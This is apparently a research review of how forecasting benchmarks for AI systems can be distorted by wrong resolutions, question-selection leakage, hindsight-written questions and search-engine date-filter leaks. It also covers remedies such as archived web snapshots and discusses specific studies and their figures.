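The calculations so far assume that the errors are random, but a worst-case bound can be calculated without that assumption. Under the Brier score, reversing a resolution moves the gap between any two forecasters by twice the difference between their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 30% and another says 50%. If the question resolves No, they score 0.09 and 0.25, and the first leads by 0.16. If it resolves Yes, they score 0.49 and 0.25, and the second leads by 0.24. Reversing the resolution therefore moves the gap by 0.40.

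If 5% of a benchmark's questions are contested, and two forecasters differ by an average of 0.2 on them, reversing those resolutions can move the average gap by up to

2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Reaching the full 0.02 requires every reversal to help the same forecaster. If the contested resolutions were independent coin tosses, they would add a standard deviation of only about 0.0014 to the average gap on a 1,000-question benchmark. So a small share of contested questions usually does little harm unless something makes the resolutions favor one forecaster.

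Some published gaps are small enough for wrong resolutions to matter even when models' forecasts differ only modestly. On *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.217, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.220. If 5% of questions were contested, an average difference of three percentage points between two models' forecasts on those questions could erase the largest of these gaps. The two best models in Turtel and colleagues' study had Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653 on 965 questions. Reversing the resolution of a single question on which their average forecasts differed by 24 points could close that gap.

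Small samples are just as vulnerable to wrong resolutions. In August 2026, Dominus calculated that superforecasters had beaten the market price on ForecastBench by 0.0173, based on only 57 resolved market questions. Cassi, an AI forecasting system, had beaten it by 0.0220 on a different set of questions. Reversing one resolution in the superforecasters' favor, on a question where they and the market were 13 points apart, would have closed the gap with Cassi. Reversing one against them, on a question with a 49-point difference, would have erased their lead over the market. There is no evidence that any of the 57 resolutions is wrong, but evaluators could check them all by hand in about 12 hours at the pace of Bosse and colleagues' checker.

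### Errors that follow a pattern

Many plausible errors involve a number close to a threshold, as when an agency rounds an unemployment rate to 5.0%. These may do less damage than random errors. If a fraction *h* of resolutions are reversed at random, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score rises by *h*(1 − 2*p*)², where *p* is the forecast probability. With *h* = 5%, the increase is 0.046 for a 2% forecast and 0.002 for a 40% forecast. If forecasters can see that the result will be close, their forecasts will already be near 50%, so a reversal will barely change their scores.

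Threshold errors become more serious when they all go in one direction. Karger and colleagues counted 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from ACLED, a conflict database; Paleka and colleagues reproduce this count. The ACLED questions used two templates, both comparing a month's events with an average from the preceding year. If ACLED later added events it had missed, many close questions could switch from No to Yes together, and forecasters who habitually gave higher probabilities would gain on all of them. *Two Models of Event Finality* (2026), which compares Polymarket and Kalshi, points out that contracts on the same event can also differ in whether they accept such corrections.

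A resolver that overlooks obscure events also errs toward No. If it misses 10% of Yes outcomes and makes no other mistakes, an event with a true probability of 50% has a recorded probability of 45%, and forecasters who underestimate such events look better than they are. In Bosse and colleagues' data, the AI forecasters gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, while only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. To explain even the smallest gap, the resolver would have to miss about eight Yes outcomes per hundred questions. The human checker found one, so most of the models' lean toward Yes was probably real.

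A subtler problem arises when the resolver and a forecaster use the same model, because both may misread a rule in the same way or trust the same unreliable source. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for GPT-5. If 2% of the resolutions were reversals and all of them favored Gemini, its forecasts would have to differ from GPT-5's by an average of 37 or 38 points on those questions to account for its whole lead. That seems unlikely. But at 9.8%, the top of the interval for the resolver's error rate, a difference of about 8 points would be enough. The study did not measure this effect, and it used its Claude tiebreaker only on questions where the Gemini agents disagreed. Resolving all the questions again with another company's model would test for it directly. *Validating the Comparison, Not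 Just the Scorer* (2026), which used a Claude judge that graded some of Claude's own outputs, explicitly does not treat the result as an independent rating.

Annulment can distort scores even if every remaining resolution is correct. Suppose each of 100 questions has a 20% chance of Yes, and 20 end in Yes. The organizers annul five of those 20 because the event happened in a form that the rules did not foresee, a problem that never arises for questions that end in No. Now 15 of 95 questions resolve Yes, or 15.8%. On the full set, forecasting the true probability of 20% gives a better (lower) mean Brier score than forecasting 15%, 0.160 against 0.1625. On the remaining questions it gives a worse one, 0.135 against 0.133. Annulment is harmless on average when the reason for it is unrelated to the outcome and the forecasts, as might be true when a government shutdown stops a data series.

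Finally, a forecaster can gain by predicting how the resolver will interpret the rules. Some of this is legitimate. In 2024, Polymarket settled its US presidential election market on media calls and Kalshi settled on the inauguration, so the correct probabilities could differ. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* attributes much of the persistent price difference between the two platforms to differences in such rules. When the wording is vague, it is less clear what a score means. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that Zelenskyy will wear what most informed people would call a suit, but only a 10% chance that the token holders will vote Yes. Reporting 10% gives a better expected Brier score than reporting 70% (0.09 rather than 0.45), but the improvement comes from predicting the vote, not from predicting what Zelenskyy will wear.

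It might be possible to detect contamination, or too much optimization for a benchmark, by checking whether a system matches known wrong answers unusually often. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for reward models, which are AI systems that grade other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with detected labeling errors 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with either problem.

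### What happened when researchers changed the labels

The closest thing to a rescored forecasting benchmark comes from medicine. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four AI models whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed or stopped early, then scored the same forecasts under three definitions of early stopping. The first counted every stopped trial. The second dropped trials whose stated reason for stopping involved recruitment, administration or the sponsor. The third kept only stops for lack of efficacy or futility. The constant forecast in the last row is the completion rate among older trials.

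| | All stops | Some reasons dropped | Efficacy or futility only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 675 | 578 | 541 |
| Share completed | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Brier | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.5, Brier | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Brier | 0.130 | 0.112 | 0.096 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Brier | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.201 |
| Constant forecast, Brier | 0.193 | 0.106 | 0.057 |

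The order of the models never changed, but Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 fell from 0.028 to 0.006. Claude beat the constant forecast by 0.092 under the first definition but lost to it by 0.032 under the third. Statistical recalibration put all four models ahead of the constant forecast again, so their original forecasts still distinguished between the trials but were poorly calibrated to the new mix of outcomes.

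Fezzi did not correct mistaken labels, and each definition gives a reasonable question. The models also recognized many of the trials, so the scores are a poor guide to forecasting skill. The exercise is most useful for understanding annulment, because the trials that the stricter definitions remove all ended the same way.

Outside forecasting, researchers have corrected labels directly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 image-recognition models on part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark. The best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but only about 5% of model pairs swapped places (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90). In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), rankings also stayed largely stable across 1,000 simulations of random labeling errors. Both results fit the algebra for random errors, although *XL-SafetyBench* notes that its simulations cannot rule out systematic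 bias.

*BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places in the rankings, somewhat more than removing the same number of questions at random.

The clearest change at the top of a ranking comes from *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), which examined a benchmark whose faulty check passed AI agents that had not completed their tasks. Of 4,320 attempts, 1,244 passed only because of the fault, and none failed because of it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest under the original labels, at 98.0%, although its lead was not statistically significant. After the correction, two Qwen models ranked above it, and the better of the two scored 73.1%.

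## Can the choice of past questions give away their answers?

A correctly resolved question can still be useless in a backtest if the model can deduce the answer from the fact that someone chose the question. This is called logical leakage, and it can happen even if the model has no search engine and no memory of the event. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine using that question in a backtest in 2025, after her death. A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can reason that she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could not yet have resolved to Yes. If it has a recorded answer, that answer must be No.

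More often, the answer people can deduce is Yes. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve Yes on any day, but it can't resolve No until 2036. If it appears in a set of questions that had resolved by 2024, the answer must be Yes.

This kind of selection also lowers the measured accuracy of forecasters who don't exploit it. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions about whether various events will happen by 2036, each with a true chance of 20%, and 20 of the events happen in the first year. A researcher who then keeps only resolved questions gets those 20, all resolved Yes. A forecaster who correctly said 20% scores 0.64 on every one, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

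Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the evaluation. For a fixed dataset, this condition has to hold when the researchers select the questions, even if models answer them much later. Suppose researchers in August 2024 collected only questions that had already resolved, and one of them asked whether an event would happen by December 2024. Its answer must be Yes, because a No could not have been confirmed until December, and a model tested in 2026 could still infer this. Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting questions whose deadlines have passed, regardless of when each one resolved.

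### How many questions fail the test

Paleka and colleagues checked two published datasets for this fault. Halawi and colleagues built the first for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which presented an AI system as close to human accuracy. They selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 but did not remove those with later deadlines, such as the Sudan question. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early and so required no forecasting.

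The second dataset, from *PROPHET* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), combined Metaculus questions that resolved in August 2024 with earlier ones from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. At least 10% of these questions were trivial to forecast for anyone who knew they had resolved by then. Paleka and colleagues presented their audit at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, apparently with both figures unchanged.

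If a model would otherwise have forecast 50% on the affected questions, deducing their answers would improve its average Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. If it would have forecast 20% and the answers were all Yes, the gains would be 0.024 and 0.064. These figures show what a model could gain, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that any published result depended on the fault.

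*PROPHET* has another selection problem, which the audit did not cover. Tao and colleagues wanted to exclude questions that nobody could have answered from the available news. For each article they used a language model to estimate

P(correct answer | the reported event happens) − P(correct answer | it does not happen),

and in a revised version of the benchmark they put a question in the main set only if at least one article scored above 0.7. The trouble is that the formula uses the correct answer. If all the news pointed toward one outcome and the other one occurred, the question is likely to fail the filter, so the main set will contain too few surprises.

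The effect is probably modest, because the revised version has 612 questions in the main set and only 43 outside it. In the worst case, the outcome favored by the news failed to occur in all 43. If that outcome occurred in 80% of all 655 questions, it would occur in 86% of the main set, and a somewhat overconfident forecaster would look well calibrated.

### Questions written after the event

When researchers select old questions, they at least know that someone once wanted the answer. But many researchers need more questions than the platforms supply, so they write new ones from news articles about past events. For *ForecastQA* (2020), crowdworkers read an article and imagined going back to a day before its publication. They had to write questions that people in the "past" could guess at but not answer with certainty.

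Language models now write forecasting questions. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes Daily Oracle, a benchmark that grows every day. Its system picks six articles a day and prompts a model to write two yes-or-no questions and two four-option questions about each. The model also writes the three wrong options for each four-option question. Another model then rates each question on seven criteria, including whether it leaks information and whether the answer is too obvious, and rejects any that score below 13 out of 14. The version analyzed in the paper has 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024.

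One question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street, Detroit, in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this in October 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, although they call the judgment subjective. Another asks how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse will cross "as reported by February 2024." Astronomers had calculated the path long before, so this question tests knowledge rather than forecasting.

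The Detroit question shows why hindsight matters. Suppose such an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, and a writer who works from the news is 100,000 times as likely to produce the question if the event happened. Given that the question was written, the odds that the event happened are about 10 to 1, or 91%. A forecaster who knows where the question came from can therefore answer 91% without learning anything about Detroit. A sensible forecaster who doesn't know this will answer almost 0%, and will get nearly the worst possible score if it did happen.

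The bias comes from news coverage. Reporters cover schools that close in Nevada but rarely write that schools in Washington stayed open, so a question writer who relies on their articles will ask mostly about things that happened.

News coverage also creates survivorship bias, which can make studies of investment funds overstate returns when they leave out the funds that closed. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024 it would have been natural to ask about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been $0. But journalists stop writing about the company after it closes, so a system that generates questions from late-2025 news will probably never produce that question. The remaining questions are about companies that survived, so a forecaster who ignores the risk of collapse looks better than one who allows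 for it.

### What a small classifier can find

Paleka and colleagues measured how much the questions themselves reveal by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict answers from the question text alone, without news articles. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones. For yes-or-no questions, they balanced the answers so that always answering Yes or always answering No would score 50%. The last column below shows how much of the gap between chance and perfect accuracy DeBERTa closed, which makes the two question formats easier to compare.

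| Questions | Chance | Classifier's accuracy | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | Up to 80% | 73% |
| Rebuilt Daily Oracle method, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Manifold | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 50% | 55% | 10% |

The 55% result on four-option questions is more than double the chance rate, while the 55% on Metaculus is barely above the 50% expected by chance (assuming, as seems likely, that the Metaculus and Manifold questions were yes-or-no). The rebuilt version used a newer model and improved prompts to write the questions, which seems to have removed some of the clues but far from all.

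The paper's main text and appendix differ on the highest figure. The main text reports accuracies over 80% on Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions, while the appendix that describes the test reports up to 80% on the four-option questions. The table follows the appendix, which is more detailed.

Daily Oracle used a filter that was meant to reject questions that leaked information. Four annotators rated 60 questions, and the filter's decisions matched their consensus 85% of the time. But people who read one question at a time can't easily notice a pattern that runs through thousands of them. For example, the correct option comes from a journalist's article and the three wrong ones from a language model, so they may differ slightly in style. Training the classifier on the options alone, without the question, would show how much of its accuracy comes from such differences.

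High accuracy without documents may come partly from legitimate clues. A classifier could learn from earlier questions that incumbents usually win or that committees usually approve bills, and using such regularities is a normal part of forecasting. Paleka and colleagues believe that DeBERTa found only easy shortcuts, which is plausible for such a weak model, but they did not identify what it had learned. The small edge on Metaculus could be due to a real regularity or to chance. They don't give the number of test questions, and if there were 400, an accuracy of 55% would be only two standard errors above 50%.

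The test also shows what a model could exploit after training on similar questions, not what chatbots do when they first see the benchmark. Dai and colleagues found that language models' accuracy fell for more recent events, dropping between 2020 and 2024 by an average of about 22% on yes-or-no questions and 11% on four-option ones. Clues in the wording should work about as well for a 2024 event as for a 2020 one, so the models were probably relying at least partly on their knowledge of the world.

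### Attempts at a repair

An obvious fix is to add questions with the opposite answer. Dai and colleagues told their model to write two questions for each article, one with the answer Yes and one with the answer No. Paleka had tried something similar with other co-authors in 2024, making small changes to news-based questions so that they resolved the other way.

Rewording some questions so that the answer is No defeats a forecaster who always says Yes, but Paleka and colleagues consider it only a partial fix, because the questions remain too specific. The new wording can also contain clues. One Daily Oracle question asks whether the key prosecution witness in Donald Trump's New York trial will be "someone other than" Michael Cohen. The phrase strongly suggests that the source article named Cohen, and the answer is No.

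Balancing the answers also gives the dataset an unrealistic base rate. If half of a set of very specific events happened, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance has an average Brier score of 0.49. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% gets a better score, 0.25. The first forecaster would do far better than the second in the real world, where nearly all such events don't happen.

Another approach is to drop the answer options. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated questions with short free-text answers, such as a name or a place. Shashwat Goel and Jonas Geiping had also worked on the audit. The team started with about 248,000 articles and 745,000 candidate questions. A second model rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer, and then chose the best question from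 each article.

Over 40% of the chosen questions still contained the answer word for word, even though the prompt prohibited this. The second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these cases, and a simple text search removed the rest. After further filtering, about 52,000 questions remained.

Chandak and colleagues then tested whether the cleaning mattered by training the same model, Qwen3-8B, on different versions of the data. Training on 30,000 uncleaned questions made it a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaked answers improved it, and training on 10,000 fully filtered questions improved it more. This is stronger evidence of harm than the classifier test because it shows that flawed questions changed how well a model forecast. However, the result concerns training, and a model that only takes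 a test has less opportunity to learn to look for leaked answers.

A text search can't remove everything that hindsight adds. One of the generated questions asks whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by July 17, 2025. It omits the name but presupposes that parliament will confirm someone by that date. A forecaster in early July would have had to consider a delay or a failed vote. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news biases the dataset and that late reporting makes some events easier to "predict". For their own test set, they used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known, then reviewed the remaining questions by hand, which left 302 of the original 1,000.

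The most reliable fix is to write the questions before the outcomes are known, as Bosse and colleagues did, and keep all of them until their deadlines. Researchers can then use the questions for backtests, although they have to wait for the first set to resolve. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,907 resolved questions that the company uses for backtesting, with web pages it saved before each question resolved. Writing questions in advance prevents hindsight from shaping them, but the benchmark must still avoid adding each question as soon as it resolves, because questions about events that happen early would then enter first, as in the Sudan example.

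### Do shared shortcuts change the ranking?

Developers often use a backtest only to find out which of two systems is better. If both can exploit the same flaws, their scores may be too good but still in the right order. Chandak and colleagues make this argument about late-reported events, and Paleka and colleagues accept that some flaws might not affect relative comparisons. FutureSearch also says that rankings from its backtests track those from live questions. That is encouraging, but the company was testing its own benchmark, and the result is little evidence about questions that a model wrote from later news.

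The argument fails when systems exploit the flaws to different degrees. One developer may have trained its model on questions from the same generator, or one model may be better at recognizing a backtest and reasoning about how someone chose the questions. A model that follows the instruction to treat the as-of date as today then loses to one that ignores it. Even a small advantage can change the ranking. FutureSearch's forecaster led the best single model in its comparison by 0.010, on a scale that combines Brier scores with a similar measure for numerical questions. On yes-or-no questions, a rival could gain that much by deducing the answers to 4% of them, if it would otherwise have given those questions a 50% probability.

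Comparisons between AI and human forecasters are even less reliable if the people forecast the questions live. In 2021, a human forecaster had to estimate an elderly queen's chance of surviving another five years without any clue from the question's selection, because nobody had yet filtered the questions by whether they had an answer.

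## How often does web search reveal the outcome in a backtest?

A well-chosen question is still a poor test if the forecaster can look up what happened. Most AI forecasters search the web, and in a backtest researchers often rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 past questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Even with the filter on, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

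### Why old search results contain new information

The text on a page may be much newer than the date a search engine gives the page. One of the questions, from November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's results from before November 2021 included a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its editors had added launches through 2023. The results also included a 2016 article whose own text didn't reveal the outcome, but a list of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

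Comments, advertisements and live data can also reveal information from after the cutoff date. *AIA Forecaster* describes a search about Tapestry's stock with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. The search service returned the share price from July 2025, taken from a live widget.

Some dates are wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date would not have caught the error. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict, even though its web address dates it to June 2025. A forecaster can infer the answer because the timeline mentions no war.

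The order of the results can also leak information. Google ranks old pages with today's algorithms, so it may favor pages that became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a limit before 2020, the first result had a wrong date and the second explained the Electoral College. Few people searching for "jan 6" would have wanted that explanation before a crowd stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every word on such a page is old, its high rank hints at what happened. This effect is strongly suspected but unproven, because nobody can rerun the Google of 2018 for comparison.

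Revised datasets can also leak later information into a backtest. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) re-examined a COVID-19 forecasting test of ERA, an AI system that writes scientific software. The test, which Aygün and colleagues had published in *Nature*, did not account for later revisions to the data. Bracher and Funk conclude that this omission explains virtually all of ERA's apparent gain.

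### What El Lahib and colleagues measured

The questions came from Metaculus tournaments and resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, El Lahib and colleagues had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries, then collected about 100 pages from each search engine, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page with the question and its correct answer, and scored any later information from 0 to 4. The last two columns show the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

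| Score | What the later information does | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or it is irrelevant | | |
| 1 | Concerns the topic but doesn't help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | Hints weakly at the answer | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Points strongly to the answer or settles part of it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people scored 134 of the pages for comparison. The model gave the same score 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores. But each question's result depends on the highest score among about 100 pages, so even rare errors can affect many questions. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to just 2 pages in 1,000, about 18% of questions would have a false 4. A check of 134 pages can't rule out an error rate that low. The 41% and 55% could therefore be somewhat too high, though the examples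 show that the problem is real.

Searches with older cutoffs leak more because people have had longer to update the pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained some later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested how much the leaks help. They asked gpt-oss-120b to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, using different sets of the pages Google returned. Every question had at least one page with a score of 4.

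| Pages the model received | Average number | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Score 0 only | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The paper's headline figures of 0.10 and 0.24 are the 0.108 and 0.242 in this table. Leaks would improve the average score less in an ordinary backtest, which would also include questions without a revealing page. If the improvement of 0.134 applied to 41% of questions and the rest didn't change, the average would improve by 0.055. That is still about three times the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in early 2026. The estimate holds only if a forecaster makes full use of the leaks. In the experiment, the model received only the leaky pages, whereas a real system has to notice them among dozens of others.

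A model that found the answer and based its forecast on it would score close to 0. The median score with strongly leaky pages was 0.014, so the model usually did this, and a few large misses must account for most of the 0.108 mean. The prompt may have contributed to those misses, since it included the statements that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied" and that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. A model that relied less on the pages, or one with a different prompt, could get quite different results from them.

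### Did the cleaning also remove legitimate evidence?

It is odd that 73 clean pages per question were no better than no pages at all. One explanation is that the cleaning removed the most useful sources, since the best pages on a topic are often ones that people keep updating. The missile database is an example, although its 2021 question was too old to be part of the experiment. A forecaster in 2021 could legitimately have used its decades of launch records to estimate how often North Korea tests missiles. But the database also listed later launches, so anyone who keeps only clean pages has to discard all of it.

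The search may also have been too crude to help. In tests of the AIA system, three fixed queries to the weaker of two search services improved the Brier score only from 0.1230 to 0.1217. Letting the model choose its own searches on the better service improved it to 0.1140. El Lahib and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but replacing each leaky page with an archived copy from before the cutoff would. They suggest testing archived copies in future work.

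If evidence available before the forecast date would have improved the forecasts, 0.242 is the wrong baseline and the experiment overstates the inflation. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an archive of pages saved before the forecast date, and its Brier score improved by about 0.03. Their questions were different, but a similar improvement here would reduce the estimated inflation from 0.13 to about 0.10.

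Paleka and colleagues warn that removing pages can also lead researchers to overestimate a forecaster's ability. Suppose an article said in June that peace talks were failing, and its publisher rewrote it in August when the two sides signed a deal. A filter that removes the article because of its August text also removes the June version, which would have misled a forecaster that didn't know the outcome.

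### Why 1.65% and 41% may describe similar leakage

The *AIA Forecaster* report estimates that only 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. This seems to contradict El Lahib and colleagues, but they were counting questions with at least one bad page. If each result leaks with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* results leaks is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

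With *r* = 1.65%, the share of questions with at least one leaked result would be 15% for 10 results per question, 56% for 50 and 81% for 100 if leaks were independent. In practice, leaks tend to cluster on certain questions, so the true shares will be lower.

The share of questions with a leak can also be converted into a share of pages. For the 93 questions in the forecasting experiment, an average of 2.6 out of roughly 100 pages revealed the answer. If that is typical of the 41% of questions that had any such page, only about 1% of all the pages Google returned revealed an answer. The two audits used different definitions and search services, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but their results don't clearly disagree.

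The 1.65% also looks too low. An AI judge flagged 236 of 4,411 search results, and a manual check of 502 results found real leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged ones and 9 of the 421 unflagged ones. The report estimates from this that there were 47 real leaks among all the flagged results and 26 among the rest. But flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample and only 5% of the full set, so the sample's ratio of caught to missed leaks doesn't carry over to the full set. Applying the rate of 9 in 421 to all 4,175 unflagged results gives about 89 missed leaks. Together with the 47 caught leaks, that is 3.1% of all results.

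The report also tested whether leaks affected the score. Removing every flagged forecast changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it to 0.1166. These changes are small, but neither test removes the leaks that the judge missed, which are about two-thirds of the total on the corrected estimate. The system scored slightly better than the market price on 64 live markets, but worse than the price in its backtest on similar markets. Heavy leakage should produce the opposite pattern, so this comparison is better evidence against it, although 64 markets are too few for a firm conclusion.

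In the same report, gpt-oss-120b seemed to beat every other model the researchers tried in their system, with a Brier score of 0.1076. They dismissed the result after finding that 17% of the model's searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. A leakage rate measured with one model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another, even in the same system.

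### What an AI filter can catch

El Lahib and colleagues tested search engines' date limits alone, so their 41% doesn't apply directly to systems that also filter the pages. Those systems still leak, though less often. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for backtesting forecasters, checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. An AI auditor identified 137 leaks (1.37%), and human reviewers confirmed all of them. The reviewers found none in 1,000 of the remaining results, so the full sample could contain up to about 30 more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports its audit by question. The audit flagged at least one result for 14 (18%) of the 76 questions on which the system searched the web.

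The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given both the question and the correct answer. Wang and colleagues object that it can remove a genuine prediction because the prediction was right, and they cite an award forecast that it blocked even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement. Their own reviewer, an AI model, gets only the page and the cutoff date, and it withholds any page it can't date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages in the runs that used only filtered web search. Reviewing pages for all of the team's runs cost about $1,200. When a more careful version of the reviewer rechecked 3,087 pages, it found later information in only 14 that the cheaper version had let through.

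Wang and colleagues also ran what is probably the best test of how much leakage gets past a filter. Eight models forecast the same questions, once with filtered web search and once with an archive of pages captured before the cutoff, which can't contain later text. All eight did better with web search, by an average equivalent to about 0.008 in Brier score (95% interval roughly 0.001 to 0.015). Some of this advantage is probably legitimate, because the web has company and regulatory pages that the archive lacks. The largest gains were on questions about technology, health and culture, where such pages matter most. But publishers update those pages often, so leakage could produce the same pattern. If leakage explained the whole difference, the bias would be nearly as large as the 0.010 lead that FutureSearch reported for its own forecaster.

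### Smaller collections and simpler ranking

Restricting a forecaster to a dated news collection avoids most of these problems. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays events day by day, uses 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. Its developers chose a saved collection after finding faults in the Brave search engine's date limit. Wang and colleagues' archive has about 20 million captures of English-language news pages and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles.

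With a saved collection, researchers can also choose how to rank the results. Paleka and colleagues suggest TF-IDF, a formula that scores each document by how often the search words appear in it and gives rare words more weight. The formula contains no information about later events, but they warn that its results may be much worse than a modern search engine's. An older AI ranking model would be another option. Wang and colleagues used BM25, a similar formula to TF-IDF, and calculated the word statistics only from documents in the archive.

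When the models searched only the archive, they improved about four-fifths as much as when they searched both the archive and the filtered web. The gap would probably be larger for questions that depend on specialist sources.

### Saving the web in advance

FutureSearch tries to keep the breadth of web search by saving pages before anyone knows the outcome. As FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains, the company sends research agents across the web when it writes a question and stores what they find, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question. In a later backtest, the forecaster uses a tool called RetroSearch, which imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, a search works like this:

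1. RetroSearch sends the forecaster's query to a live Google search service.
2. It looks up each result among the saved pages and in other archives.
3. It removes any result for which it has no saved copy.
4. A simple language model writes new previews from the saved text.
5. The forecaster receives the results in Google's usual format.

The company built its Bench to the Future benchmarks this way. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. It includes 1,417 of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, and leaves out the other 82 because of timing problems, ambiguous criteria, doubtful resolutions or answers that people could have known beforehand. The third edition has 2,386 questions.

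Saved pages can't change, which eliminates late updates and live widgets. But RetroSearch still starts with today's Google results, whose order can reflect later events, and the same query may return different pages next month. As new articles about an event accumulate, they may also push the saved pages out of Google's top results, leaving the forecaster with less to read.

Snapshots also have to be planned, because nobody can make one for a date that has passed. Each becomes less useful as newer models are trained. The second edition covers only October to December 2025, so newer models may know the outcomes from training. Wang and colleagues instead use news captures that the nonprofit Common Crawl makes continuously for general use. They can build a test for any past date those captures cover, but they have to rely on filtered web search for pages outside the archive. Running a snapshot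 benchmark is also expensive. FutureSearch says one pass through an earlier version of the third edition cost about $2,000.

### Do snapshot scores agree with live scores?

Almost all the evidence comes from FutureSearch. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) describe the results of the first edition of *Bench to the Future* as "comparable" to those of live forecasts. Liptay and colleagues say that agents using the second edition's snapshots were more accurate than agents with access to the live web.

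The data from Bosse and colleagues support a weaker claim. Four models forecast the same questions in two ways, with similar short prompts. In one, the models read summaries of live web research that the team had gathered earlier, and in the other they did their own research in the snapshot.

| Model | Brier, live-web summaries | Brier, own research in snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.153 | 0.131 |
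| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.156 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 (1,300 questions in snapshot) | 0.163 | 0.165 |

Only Claude did much better with the snapshot, moving from second place to first. This could simply mean that Claude is good at research, since it couldn't run its own searches in the first version. With a more detailed prompt, Gemini scored 0.129 using the live-web summaries, slightly better than any of the four models did with the snapshot.

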